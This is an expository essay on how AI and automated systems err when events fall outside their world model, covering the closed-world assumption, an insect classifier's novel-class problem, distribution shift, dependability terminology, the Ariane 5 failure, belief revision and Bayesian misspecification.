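# Errors of AI systems when events fall outside their model of the world

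## What a system's model of the world contains and leaves out

Every artificial intelligence system works from a limited picture of its surroundings. A chest X-ray classifier has a list of diseases, and a household robot has a list of rooms and objects and some rules about what happens when it opens or lifts them. A system's *world model* is whatever in the system represents the current state of its surroundings and how they will change. It can take the form of rules, a probability model or the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts). Most gaps in a world model never matter, but some cause errors when an event occurs that the model cannot represent. For example, if patients arrive with a disease that did not exist when the developers collected their X-rays, the classifier assigns each of them one of the diagnoses on its list.

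In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017), a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, concluded that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world, for two reasons. The first is that nobody can list all the preconditions of an action (the qualification problem) or all its consequences (the ramification problem). In the field's stock example of the qualification problem, a car with fuel, a charged battery and working parts still won't start if there is a potato in the tail pipe. The second is that, according to machine learning theory, a learned model's error rate rises with the model's complexity and falls with the amount of training data. A model of everything would be so complex that its developers could never collect enough data to fit it.

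### Four kinds of world model

Gaps in a world model are easiest to see in a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, because a person can read the planner's model. Many planners use a notation called the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, give the action "pick" as an example. The robot may pick up an object if its hand is empty and it is at the object's location. Afterwards, the robot holds the object, its hand is no longer empty, and the object is no longer where it was. The model contains nothing else about the action, such as whether the object is hot or glued to the table.

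Xiao and colleagues represent a robot's model of the world as a set of possible states, a set of predicates (statements that are true or false of objects), a set of actions and a transition function that gives the result of each action in each state. The real kitchen may have states, predicates and transitions that the robot's model lacks. In their running example, the robot has to heat up a chicken burger. Its model may leave out the burger because the burger is in a closed fridge. It may lack the predicate that distinguishes chicken from vegetable. Or it may include the microwave and its "+" button but not the effect of pressing the button, which differs between appliances.

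A classifier has a simpler world model: a fixed list of labels and a learned way of getting from an input to one of them. In the usual neural network the last layer computes a score for each label, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(label k | input) = exp(score of k) / sum over all labels j of exp(score of j)

The sum in the denominator includes only the listed labels, so their probabilities always add up to one. "None of these" gets no probability unless the developers added a label for it.

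Other systems predict what happens next. Their world model is a probability distribution, P(next state | current state, action), which a designer writes down or a network learns from recorded experience. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how planning components in self-driving vehicles use world models to predict possible futures and pick the best course of action. Such a model can predict wrongly because the state lacks a variable, such as tyre pressure. It can also predict wrongly when it has every variable it needs, for example when the tyres grip the road less than they did during training, so that the same steering command moves the car differently.

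A language model learns to predict how a text continues, and its world model is spread through billions of weights, with no list of objects that anyone could inspect. It covers far more than the other three. But Xiao and colleagues point out that when the model has only partial information about a setting, it becomes hard to distinguish reasoning from known facts from reasoning based on hallucinated ones, which are plausible inventions. A planner without an entry for the fridge cannot produce a plan that opens it, whereas a language model can produce a fluent sentence about the fridge's contents whether or not it has any information about them.

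### The closed-world assumption

The oldest convention for handling queries about facts missing from the model is the *closed-world assumption*, under which the system treats a statement as false if it cannot derive it. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) defined the assumption for programs that answer questions from a database. For example, if an airline's database of existing flights has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, the program concludes that the flight does not connect those cities.

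Designers adopt the closed-world assumption because it reduces the number of facts they have to store. In Reiter's example, a school has four teachers and three students, and a table records four facts of the form "a teaches B". If someone asks who does not teach student B, ordinary logic returns nobody, because a missing entry proves nothing. To get the expected answer, two of the teachers, the school would also have to store the negative facts, and there are eight of them against four positive ones. In a real airline database, the negative facts would outnumber the positive ones by so much that storing them would be impractical. Under the closed-world assumption, the designer stores only the positive facts, and every query gets a definite answer.

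Reiter acknowledged that the closed-world assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain. If the school is unsure whether a certain teacher has a certain student, the table has no way to record the doubt. The assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose a database contains the statement "a or b has the property" but no proof for either one alone. The assumption then treats both as false, which contradicts the statement. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database whose clauses each contain at most one positive statement. He thought it fair to presume total knowledge in most applications, and it is fair for an airline's own timetable.

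Planners adopted the same convention. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) explains that in PDDL the designer lists the facts that hold at the start, and any fact not listed counts as false. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) points out that if a burger is missing from the list, no plan for heating it exists, even if there are burgers in the fridge. It adds that because a classical planner works with a fixed set of objects, the modeller has to guess in advance how many of each type a plan will need. When the planner finds no plan, the failure is visible. An unlisted obstacle is worse, because the planner treats the way as clear and returns a plan that looks good.

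Hodge and colleagues use the same phrase for the developers' assumption that the data a system receives in use will come from the same distribution as its training data. The two ideas are related, since in both the designers treat what they collected as all there is, but Reiter's concerns the truth of unlisted facts and does not involve statistics.

### Where an unforeseen event can fall

*AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes these gaps using four nested sets. The smallest is the *task*, the problems the system must handle to do its job. The next is the *modelled universe*, everything the system's representation can express. The *known universe* contains what the designers know about, and the *possible universe*, which is presumably unbounded, contains whatever else could exist or happen. In a narrow system, the modelled universe is no larger than the task. This is also true of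 ordinary image classifiers, because a network that learns from labelled examples acquires only the features it needs to tell those labels apart.

An event that surprises a system's makers may still lie inside the modelled universe. Such an event is a rare outlier rather than a novelty, and the system can at least represent it. Other events lie outside the model even though the designers knew of them. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car developed for the European market that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. Its engineers know that China has traffic signs but left them out because the car was not meant to be driven there. Still other events lie outside the known universe. Nobody who built a chest X-ray classifier in 2018 could have included COVID-19. Dietterich's example for automated cars is the Onewheel, a one-wheeled electric board that the rider stands on sideways.

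When designers leave out something they know about, they are making a decision, usually a reasonable one about cost. They can reverse it by collecting more images or writing another rule, or they can keep the system away from places where the thing occurs. They can do none of this for something nobody thought of. The distinction makes no difference to the machine, whose model lacks the Chinese sign in the same way as it lacks the Onewheel.

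Dietterich uses "unknown unknowns" for every aspect of the world that a system's models do not capture, including the Chinese sign, whereas in everyday use the phrase means things that nobody thought of. His "known unknowns" are the uncertain things a computer can reason about explicitly, such as which of twenty listed diseases a patient has. He uses these distinctions to divide the history of AI into three periods. Until about 1984, researchers worked mostly on fully known worlds such as chess. From about 1980, they applied probability theory to problems like medical diagnosis. He thought a third period, which deals with the unmodelled part of the world, had just begun.

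The designers' list also slightly overstates what a system's model contains, because the network may not learn everything on it. Hodge and colleagues describe a rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images, and another that the network fails to learn because the engineers tuned the training for the best overall score.

### The insect classifier

Dietterich encountered this problem in a project at Oregon State University to automate the identification of freshwater insects. The United States Environmental Protection Agency surveys these insects every year because the mix of species shows what pollutants have been in the water. Field workers collect specimens with a kicknet, and experts in the laboratory identify each insect at least to the level of genus. This identification is slow and tedious. For the project, entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54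 taxa (taxonomic groups), covering most of the stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies of the Pacific Northwest. The group trained a computer vision system on photographs of the specimens, and its accuracy on these taxa was about 90%.

The group then considered real samples. About 1,200 species of freshwater insects live in the United States and about 76,000 worldwide. A taxon may contain several species, so these numbers are not directly comparable with the 54 taxa, but the 54 clearly leave out many insects. A kicknet also picks up leaves and twigs. The group had used discriminative training, which learns boundaries that divide the space of all images into 54 regions. Every possible image lies in one of these regions, so the classifier labels even a photograph of a twig as an insect.

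Novel objects sometimes landed near the classifier's boundaries, where its confidence is low, so the system could decline to name them. The group tried a rule that rejects any object whose confidence falls below a threshold. A strict threshold rejects many insects that belong to the 54 taxa, while a lax one accepts many novel objects. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally frequent. The group's simple estimate in 2011 was 20%, meaning that the system rejected one in five familiar insects as novel and accepted one in five novel objects as familiar insects.

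Dietterich judged the classifier unusable without a solution to the problem of novel classes, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose half of a sample of 1,000 objects fall outside the 54 taxa. The rule passes 400 of the 500 insects that belong to the taxa and 100 of the 500 other objects, so a fifth of the names given are wrong. If 800 of the 1,000 objects fall outside the taxa, the rule passes 160 from each group, and half the names are wrong even if the classifier correctly identifies every insect that belongs to the taxa. The 90% figure doesn't reflect these errors because it applies only to objects within the 54 taxa. The ecologists want a count of each species, and objects outside the taxa that resemble a particular stonefly will all be added to that stonefly's count. A larger sample only adds more of them.

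*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) returns to the insect example to explain why low confidence is an unreliable sign that an item belongs to an unknown category. Rules for abstaining measure confidence only with respect to the known categories, and it is easy to construct cases where the classifier is confidently wrong about an item from outside them. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* makes the same point in the words "uncertain is not unknown". The problem persists in newer data. *AquaMonitor* (2025), a collection of images of aquatic invertebrates, has 85 classes that appear in both its training and its test data, and its test data also include classes that are missing from the training data.

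### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Machine-learning researchers usually discuss this in terms of probability distributions. Training data come from some joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the correct label. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* comes from a different distribution. For example, a twig is OOD when the training data contain only insects.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label for a given input, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that learned from pictures of dogs on grass and is then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label, "dog", is still available, and the classifier may or may not choose it. The paper's example of *semantic shift* is a fox shown to a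 classifier whose only labels are "dog" and "cat", so any label it chooses is wrong. In Dietterich's terms, the fox lies outside the modelled universe.

Researchers define semantic shift differently. Tamang and colleagues describe it in their abstract as the emergence of novel classes, but formally define it as any change in P(Y | X), which is wider. Hodge and colleagues use the term for both new classes and changes in what an existing label means. For systems that learn by trial and error, they also include changed dynamics, such as the different tyre friction. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) restricts the term to classes that did not occur in training. If doctors lower the blood pressure at which they diagnose hypertension, the same readings get new labels, which is a semantic shift under the two wider definitions but not the narrow one.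 The narrow definition is more useful for unforeseen events because it identifies cases where the system meets a kind of thing that the training labels do not include.

### Models trained on almost everything

The discussion so far assumes that the modelled universe is much smaller than the known one. Large pretrained models put that assumption in doubt because their developers train them on as much data as they can find. Dietterich claimed in 2024 that in such models the modelled universe is "nearly identical" to the known universe. The insect classifier had no spare features for representing novel objects. Dietterich thought that a Onewheel would still be novel to a large pretrained vision model, but that the model should have the right features to represent it and so distinguish it from every familiar object.

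Dietterich's claim about coverage is a judgement rather than a measured result, and he cautioned that the learned knowledge may be unreliable. New things also become known after training ends, but the weights stay the same until someone retrains the model. Still, if he is broadly right, a language model should typically fail differently from the insect classifier. It would have the words to describe the strange event, but would misdescribe it or answer as though it had never happened.

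## What counts as an error when the model does not cover the event

When the insect classifier labels a twig as a stonefly, the label is false, but it is less clear what went wrong, because the program did what its developers built it to do. Reliability engineers, the car industry and researchers who study novelty each use a different test for such cases, and the tests sometimes give different results.

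### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who build dependable computers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) starts from a system's *function*, which is what its makers intend it to do, and its *service*, which is its behaviour as users perceive it. A *failure* is an event in which the service departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the known or supposed cause of an error.

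Suppose a delivery robot's map leaves out a glass door. The omission is a fault, which stays dormant as long as the robot works elsewhere in the building. When the robot reaches the corridor with the door, it records in memory that the way is clear. This false record is an error. A failure occurs when the robot hits the glass. If someone opens the door first, the error never becomes a failure. Avižienis and colleagues describe other ways an error can end harmlessly. A redundant component may compensate for it, or new data may overwrite it before anything uses it.

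Whether something counts as an error or a failure also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the robot's camera wrongly reports a clear corridor, the camera has failed as a component. For the robot as a whole, that output is an error, and it becomes a failure only when the robot acts on it.

Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against the system's function, not against the specification, the document that describes that function. A service can match its specification in every detail and still be unacceptable to its users. The fault is then in the specification, because its writers left something out or made an unwarranted assumption. Avižienis and colleagues accept that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was a failure.

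When an event falls outside a system's model, the system often meets its specification but fails to serve its function. For example, a 2018 specification for a chest X-ray classifier might require 90% accuracy on a list of diseases, while the classifier's function is to help doctors find out what is wrong with their patients. When COVID-19 arrived, a classifier could still meet that specification but no longer serve that function.

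### Hazards without a malfunction

Carmakers faced the same problem with cameras and driving software. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) already had a series of standards, ISO 26262, for hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics malfunction. That series assumes that the intended behaviour is safe. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken and the software has no bug in the ordinary sense. ISO considers it especially relevant to functions that use machine learning, and now lists the 2022 edition as due for revision.

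The standard's central term is *functional insufficiency*, which takes two forms. The first is an insufficiency of specification, such as ISO's example of an uncommon road sign that is missing from the specification, so the car cannot process it properly. The second is a performance insufficiency, a technical limit such as the range of a sensor.

Neither form does harm until a *triggering condition* occurs, which is a specific condition in the traffic situation that sets off the dangerous behaviour. In one of ISO's examples, a car's automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the inaccurate perception, which the car always has, and the triggering condition is whatever caused the misreading on that occasion.

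This looks like a dormant fault that becomes active, and ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as faults. It keeps them separate because the remedies differ. Replacing a broken sensor fixes the fault, but replacing a working sensor with an identical one does not help when the specification omits a sign. In that case, the manufacturer has to change the specification, restrict where the feature operates, or hand control to someone else.

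ISO's test is narrower than that of Avižienis and colleagues, because it covers only safety. A gap in a car's model counts as a functional insufficiency only if it can contribute to hazardous behaviour or leave foreseeable misuse unchecked. An inability to tell a poplar from a birch, for example, would be unlikely to count.

### Whose error it is

There is a good case for calling a bad result the system's error even when the system did exactly what its specification required. The system's output is a claim about the world, and the requirements don't affect whether that claim is true. If a system labels a twig as a stonefly, an ecologist's count will be wrong even if no requirement mentioned twigs. The case is stronger for learned systems such as neural networks, because developers specify the training procedure rather than the answer to each image. Every answer is a product of that procedure,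 so if following it meant an answer was not an error, a network could never err unless its hardware broke. Calling the result the system's error is also useful in practice, because the false state is inside the machine while the system is running, and a check there may be the only way to catch it before someone acts on it.

The opposing view is that the error belongs to the designers, because the machine could not have answered correctly. The insect classifier, for example, had no label for a twig. Blaming the machine also suggests the wrong repair. A spare can replace a worn mechanical part, but a second copy of the classifier will give the same twig the same name. The cause is the list of labels, so someone has to correct the list.

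These two answers are compatible if we separate the error, which is in the machine's state, from the fault, which is in the design. Whether the designers deserve blame is still an open question. Avižienis and colleagues classify some deliberate faults as non-malicious. In these cases, developers accept a limitation to save money or preserve performance, and often recognise it as a fault only after a failure. The engineers who left Chinese signs out of a European car made such a trade-off.

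Nobody made such a decision about COVID-19. It would be odd to say that the developers of an X-ray classifier made a mistake by not listing it, although their classifier did start to fail. They could still be at fault for not giving the classifier a way to decline to answer, since they could have known that some unlisted disease would eventually appear.

### Outliers and novelties

Not every surprising observation shows that a model has a gap. *NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) calls a stimulus a *novelty* if it differs considerably from the system's model, which suggests that the model needs revising. An *outlier* is a rare event that the existing model already predicts will happen occasionally.

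Under the model "this is a fair die", ten sixes in a row have a probability of about one in 60 million. The run is an outlier because the model allows for it, whereas a roll of seven would be a novelty because the model has no such outcome. The distinction is not always sharp. Most people who saw ten sixes would conclude that the die was loaded, and they would probably be right. The model then needs revising even though it gave the run a probability above zero. One observation is often not enough to tell whether it is an outlier or a novelty, so someone has to wait for more rolls or examine the die.

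A novelty can also be irrelevant to the task. Feeney and colleagues recorded a program playing a modified version of the video game Minecraft, in which it had to build a pogo stick by following a plan of roughly 60 actions. In some episodes they added one of 51 types of object that never occur in the standard task, such as a jukebox. These objects neither helped nor hindered the program, and its behaviour stayed the same. In other episodes they fenced off the trees that supply the wood, which could make the old plan fail, or added a new species of tree that the program could harvest more efficiently. Both of these changed the program's behaviour.

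### Novelty in the world, the sensors and the system

Sensors may miss a new object, or they may detect it and the system may still not treat it as new. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) separates these cases by describing the system as an agent that operates in steps. At each step, a perceptual operator *P*, which covers the sensors and any processing outside the agent, turns the world state *w* into an observation, *x = P(w)*. The agent then combines the observation with its current internal state to produce a new internal state and an action. The framework also includes a record, *E*, of every world state the agent has experienced so far. This record is separate from the agent's memory, which may retain very little of it.

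To compare two states, the framework uses a dissimilarity function, *D*, which measures how much they differ for the purposes of the task. A new state *w′* is a *world novelty* if even the most similar state in the record is too far from it:

minimum over all *w* in *E* of *D*<sub>world</sub>(*w*, *w′*) > *δ*<sub>world</sub>

Here *δ*<sub>world</sub> is a threshold that depends on the task and the user's requirements. A change in how often familiar things occur can also count as a world novelty, so covariate shift can qualify. *Observation novelty* has the same form, with its own threshold, but its dissimilarity function compares sensor outputs.

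*Agent novelty* occurs when the agent cannot match the observation to any of its internal states, or assigns it to a special state reserved for novel inputs. The definition does not involve distance. An observation matched to the wrong familiar state does not count as agent novelty. Without its rejection rule, the insect classifier could therefore never have a case of agent novelty, whatever the photograph showed.

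None of these definitions makes novelty a bad thing. Boult and colleagues measure harm separately, as *regret*:

regret = loss from the agent's action − loss from the best action in the same situation

They tested this on CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The program loses if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart strays too far from the centre. It observes four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. It cannot observe gravity, the pole's length or any outside force. At each step it simulates both pushes and chooses the one that should bring the pole closer to upright.

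The researchers changed the hidden quantities while the program kept simulating with the old values. With a moderate change in gravity or pole length, the program balanced the pole as well as before. A steady sideways force on the cart reduced its performance, because it changes which push is right. If that force is stronger than the program's own push, the pole falls whatever the program does. The formula then gives a regret of zero, because regret measures only the loss that a better choice would have avoided.

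The framework has names for the combinations. The change in gravity is a *managed* novelty because it causes almost no regret, and also an *ignored* novelty because the program did not register it. The sideways force is also ignored, but it is harmful. An *imperceptible* novelty never shows up in the observations. The paper's example is a second, unobserved cart that has no influence on the first. In a *faux* (false) novelty, the world contains nothing new, but the observation or the agent's reaction is novel, as when a transmission glitch garbles the picture of a scene the camera has already captured. In a *unanimous* novelty, the world, the observation and the agent's reaction are all novel.

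Finally, a *nuisance* novelty is one where regret judged by the full facts differs from regret judged by what the agent could observe. For example, an invisible pendulum might sometimes swing into the pole. A program may then make the best choice that the four numbers it observes allow and still lose, even though the full facts would have shown that it should have pushed the other way.

The framework measures novelty against what a system has experienced, whereas Feeney and colleagues measure it against the system's model, and the two measures can give different results. A program with the right equations and an adjustable value for gravity can represent gravity on Mars even if it has never operated there. Mars could then be a world novelty without being a gap in the model. Conversely, if a network fails to learn a traffic sign from its training images, the sign is part of the system's experience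 but not of its model. For errors caused by gaps in a world model, comparing events with the model is more useful.

The framework's definitions are also mostly impossible to apply while a system is running. Boult and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, only an observer with the full record and the true dissimilarity function can establish that a state is a world novelty, and that regret is known only afterward. The definitions work best in experiments, where the researchers introduce the novelty themselves and so know what it is.

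### Ariane 5 and the error that raised an alarm

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. Its software used no AI, but it relied on an assumption about flight that turned out to be false. Investigators recovered the two computers where the failure began, so they could determine in detail what had happened inside them.

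The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane 5 carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4. A software routine for aligning the unit before launch kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, this allowed an interrupted countdown to restart quickly. Ariane 5 didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 would share the same software.

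The routine computed a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The developers had identified seven variables whose conversion could overflow, but they protected only four of them, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of the horizontal value on Ariane 4, because the rocket's path in the first 40 seconds kept it within the limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

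About 37 seconds into the sequence, the number became too large and the conversion produced an "Operand Error". The specification required the unit to report any such exception, store the details and shut down its processor. The standby unit did this first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then transmitted diagnostic data, which the main computer used as flight data. The main computer therefore calculated a large correction for a deviation that had not occurred, and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces pulled it apart.

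The overflow was what Avižienis and colleagues call a *detected* error, one that a message or signal indicates. They call an error *latent* if it is present without any signal. The resulting error in the next component, the main computer's wrong value for the rocket's orientation, was latent because nothing in the calculation marked the numbers as diagnostic output. The main computer was designed to switch to the other unit if the active one failed, but the other unit had already stopped.

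This looks like what Boult and colleagues call a unanimous novelty, which the agent correctly detects. The flight path was new to the unit, its sensors measured the new velocity correctly, and the software stopped because it could not handle the value. The rocket was still lost, because detecting an event outside the model does no good if the response rests on another false assumption. The designers of the shutdown rule had assumed that any exception would come from a random hardware fault, which a backup can handle, but the backup ran the same software and could not handle the value either.

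The case also raises the question of whose error it was. The board remarked that the unit's supplier "was only following the specification given to it". The project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, although they had the data. The omission resembles the Chinese sign more than COVID-19, since the designers knew about what they left out. The board blamed specification and design errors in the software. *An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure* (1997) interprets the board's report as blaming poor software engineering, and gives a different account of the real causes from a system engineering perspective.

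The board recommended that no sensor should ever stop sending its best-effort data. This makes sense for Ariane, because the unit could have kept estimating the rocket's orientation, and the number that overflowed had no purpose in flight. It would be a poor rule for the insect classifier, because its best guess for a twig is a wrong name. A system with gaps in its model needs to send a warning with its estimate, and the component that receives the estimate needs a way to use the warning.

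A system can also err in its warnings. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a *false alarm*, where the detecting mechanism signals a loss of function that has not happened, from an *unsignalled failure*, where the service fails without warning. The insect group's rejection rule made both errors.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the criteria to four invented cases in which an automated car meets something outside its model. In the first, the car does not recognise a foreign speed-limit sign but happens to be driving below the limit. In the second, it passes an unfamiliar statue beside the road without registering it as new. In the third, it stops safely after detecting an object in its lane that it cannot classify. In the fourth, it mistakes an unfamiliar sign for a vehicle and brakes hard in fast traffic.

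| Case | Failure? | Functional insufficiency? | Kind of novelty | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right by luck (speed limit) | No, but a latent error | Yes, if missing the sign could be dangerous elsewhere | Ignored | None |
| Harmless novelty (statue) | No | No | Ignored | None |
| Justified refusal (safe stop) | Depends on whether the car's function includes stopping for unknown objects | Yes, if the car would have been dangerous without the stop | Unanimous | None, if stopping was the best action |
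| Confident wrong answer (hard braking) | Yes, unsignalled | Yes | Ignored | High |

The hard braking is an error by every criterion that measures harm. The kind of novelty does not identify it as one, because "ignored" applies equally to the misread sign and the statue. The number of novelties a system fails to notice is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

Regret is zero for both the lucky car and the car that passes the statue, but the other two criteria distinguish them because the lucky car has an error in its state and a gap in its specification. On another road, the same gap could lead to an accident. Over many unfamiliar speed limits, the lucky car's total regret would rise above zero, while the total from passing statues would stay at zero. A test with only a few unfamiliar events can easily miss this difference.

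The safe stop is the hardest case to judge because the verdict depends on what people want from the car. A passenger who needs to reach a hospital may regard the stop as a failure, while an engineer may regard it as correct service because the car had no safe way to find out what the object was. If the object was an empty plastic bag, driving on would have been better, so there is regret when the stop is judged by the full facts. If the car's sensors could not have distinguished the bag from a rock, there may be no regret when the stop is judged by the car's observations. The bag is then a nuisance novelty, and designers who penalise the car for stopping will also teach it to drive over rocks, since it cannot tell the two apart.

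## How inference goes wrong when every available hypothesis is false

The car that mistakes an unfamiliar sign for a vehicle draws a false conclusion from a real observation. How such a mistake arises depends on how the system reasons. A program that uses logic may reach a contradiction, which is at least easy to detect. One that uses probabilities usually keeps running and can become more confident with every observation, even though all its hypotheses are false.

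### Contradictions and how to withdraw a conclusion

The delivery robot's map leaves out a glass door. Under the closed-world assumption, its program infers that the corridor contains no obstacle because the map lists none. When the robot bumps into the glass, its sensor reports "the corridor is blocked", but the program can still derive "the corridor is not blocked" from the map.

In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a program holds both "the corridor is blocked" and "the corridor is not blocked". From the first, it may infer "the corridor is blocked or the building is on fire", because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is true. The second belief rules out the blocked corridor, so the building must be on fire. The same two steps would prove that the building is not on fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*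 (2006) explains that if a set of beliefs includes all its own logical consequences, it can be inconsistent only by containing every sentence in the language. A real program might never run the proof about the fire, but there would be no logical grounds for trusting the answers it did return.

The trouble arises because classical logic is *monotonic*, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. In 1980 Reiter, who had earlier defined the closed-world assumption, proposed *default logic*, which lacks this property. A default rule applies only as long as nothing contradicts it. For example, a program can infer that a bird flies if nothing known contradicts this. Adding the facts that the bird is a penguin and that penguins don't fly removes the conclusion. The robot's designers could write a similar rule, "if the map shows no obstacle, and nothing contradicts the corridor being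 clear, then it is clear". After the bump, the program would drop its conclusion without contradicting itself.

Default rules can conflict. In the standard example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Applying either rule blocks the other, so there are two acceptable sets of conclusions. A cautious program accepts only what appears in both sets, so it draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist.

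*Belief revision* deals with the same problem by changing the stored beliefs. The dominant theory is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. To accept a new sentence *p*, a program first removes enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply "not *p*". It then adds *p* and everything that follows from it. If *K* is the original set of beliefs, ÷ means removal and + means addition, the revised set is

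*K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ not-*p*) + *p*

There are usually several ways to do the removal. Suppose the robot has stored "every obstacle in this corridor is on the map" and "the map shows no obstacle in this corridor". Together these beliefs imply that the corridor is clear, and dropping either one avoids the contradiction. AGM leaves the choice to a selection function, which designers can base on a ranking of how useful each belief is. If they rank the belief that the map is complete lower, the program correctly drops it. If they rank it higher, the program keeps it and concludes that the map must show an obstacle.

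The result also depends on how the program stores its beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people and a vote in parliament, and the example carries over to robots. One robot stores "the corridor is clear" and "the lift is reachable" as separate facts. Another stores "the corridor is clear" and "the lift is reachable if and only if the corridor is clear". Both start with the same beliefs about the corridor and the lift. After a bump shows that the corridor is blocked, the first robot keeps the belief that it can reach the lift, while the second concludes that it cannot.

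AGM revision always accepts the new sentence, even if it comes from a broken sensor. In 1997 Makinson proposed *screened revision*, in which a program holds some core beliefs immune from revision and rejects any input that contradicts them. This protects the program from garbled readings, but also makes it reject true reports of events its designers thought impossible. The Ariane 5 engineers assumed that the horizontal value would stay within its limit, and that assumption would have been a natural choice for a core belief.

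Neither default logic nor AGM adds words to the program's language. An AGM revision changes a set of sentences to include a new one from the same language, and the theory's "possible worlds" are the largest consistent sets of sentences in that language. If the robot's language includes "blocked" but has no term for doors, the robot can learn that the corridor is blocked but not that the obstacle is a door somebody could open. If the language doesn't include "blocked" either, the program cannot reason about the bump until an engineer decides how to describe it.

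### Probabilities of zero

Programs that reason with probabilities update them with Bayes' rule:

P(hypothesis | observation) = P(observation | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(observation)

In Bayes' rule, the *prior*, P(hypothesis), is the probability of the hypothesis before the observation, and the *posterior* is its probability afterward. If the prior is zero, the posterior is zero whatever the observation. A diagnostic program that gives a disease zero probability will therefore still give it zero probability after a million patients with that disease. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, write that for such a reasoner the truth must be "always already partially believed" before it can become known.

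The rule also breaks down if the observation itself had probability zero. The denominator is the total probability of the observation across all the hypotheses. If a program considers various loaded dice, all with faces numbered one to six, and then observes a seven, the calculation is zero divided by zero, which has no value. (An exact measurement of a continuous quantity such as length always has probability zero. The rule then uses probability densities, and the problem arises when all of those are zero.)

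Designers often avoid zero probabilities by giving everything a small positive probability. This helps when something they listed but thought impossible turns out to be true. But suppose they add the outcome "any other number" to the dice program and give it a one-in-a-million chance under every hypothesis. The program no longer crashes when a seven appears, but since the seven is equally unlikely under every hypothesis, the hypotheses keep the same probabilities as before.

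### The closest false hypothesis

More often, the observation is possible under every hypothesis, but all the hypotheses are false. Statisticians call this *misspecification*. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) calls a model correctly specified only if a single setting of its parameters matches the true probabilities for every action the agent can take.

Suppose a program assumes that a coin's probability of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6 and initially treats the two values as equally likely. The coin then lands heads in 18 of 20 flips. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The final odds are 1.5<sup>18−2</sup> = 1.5<sup>16</sup>, or about 657 to 1, so the program assigns a 99.8% probability to 0.6. It does so because 0.4 fits the data even worse, although a coin with a 0.6 probability of heads gives 18 or more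 heads in 20 flips only about 0.36% of the time.

The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* makes "fits worse" precise. If P is the true distribution and Q is the one that a hypothesis predicts, then

D(P‖Q) = sum over outcomes *y* of P(*y*) × log(P(*y*) / Q(*y*))

If the coin's true probability of heads is 0.9, the divergence is about 0.23 for the hypothesis 0.6 and 0.55 for 0.4, using natural logarithms. The logarithm of the odds for 0.6 grows by the difference, 0.324, per flip on average. Over 20 flips this adds up to about 6.5, and e<sup>6.5</sup> is roughly the 657 found above. After 200 flips with the same share of heads, the odds for 0.6 would be more than 10<sup>28</sup> to 1. More data would increase the program's confidence in a false hypothesis, because no better one is available to it.

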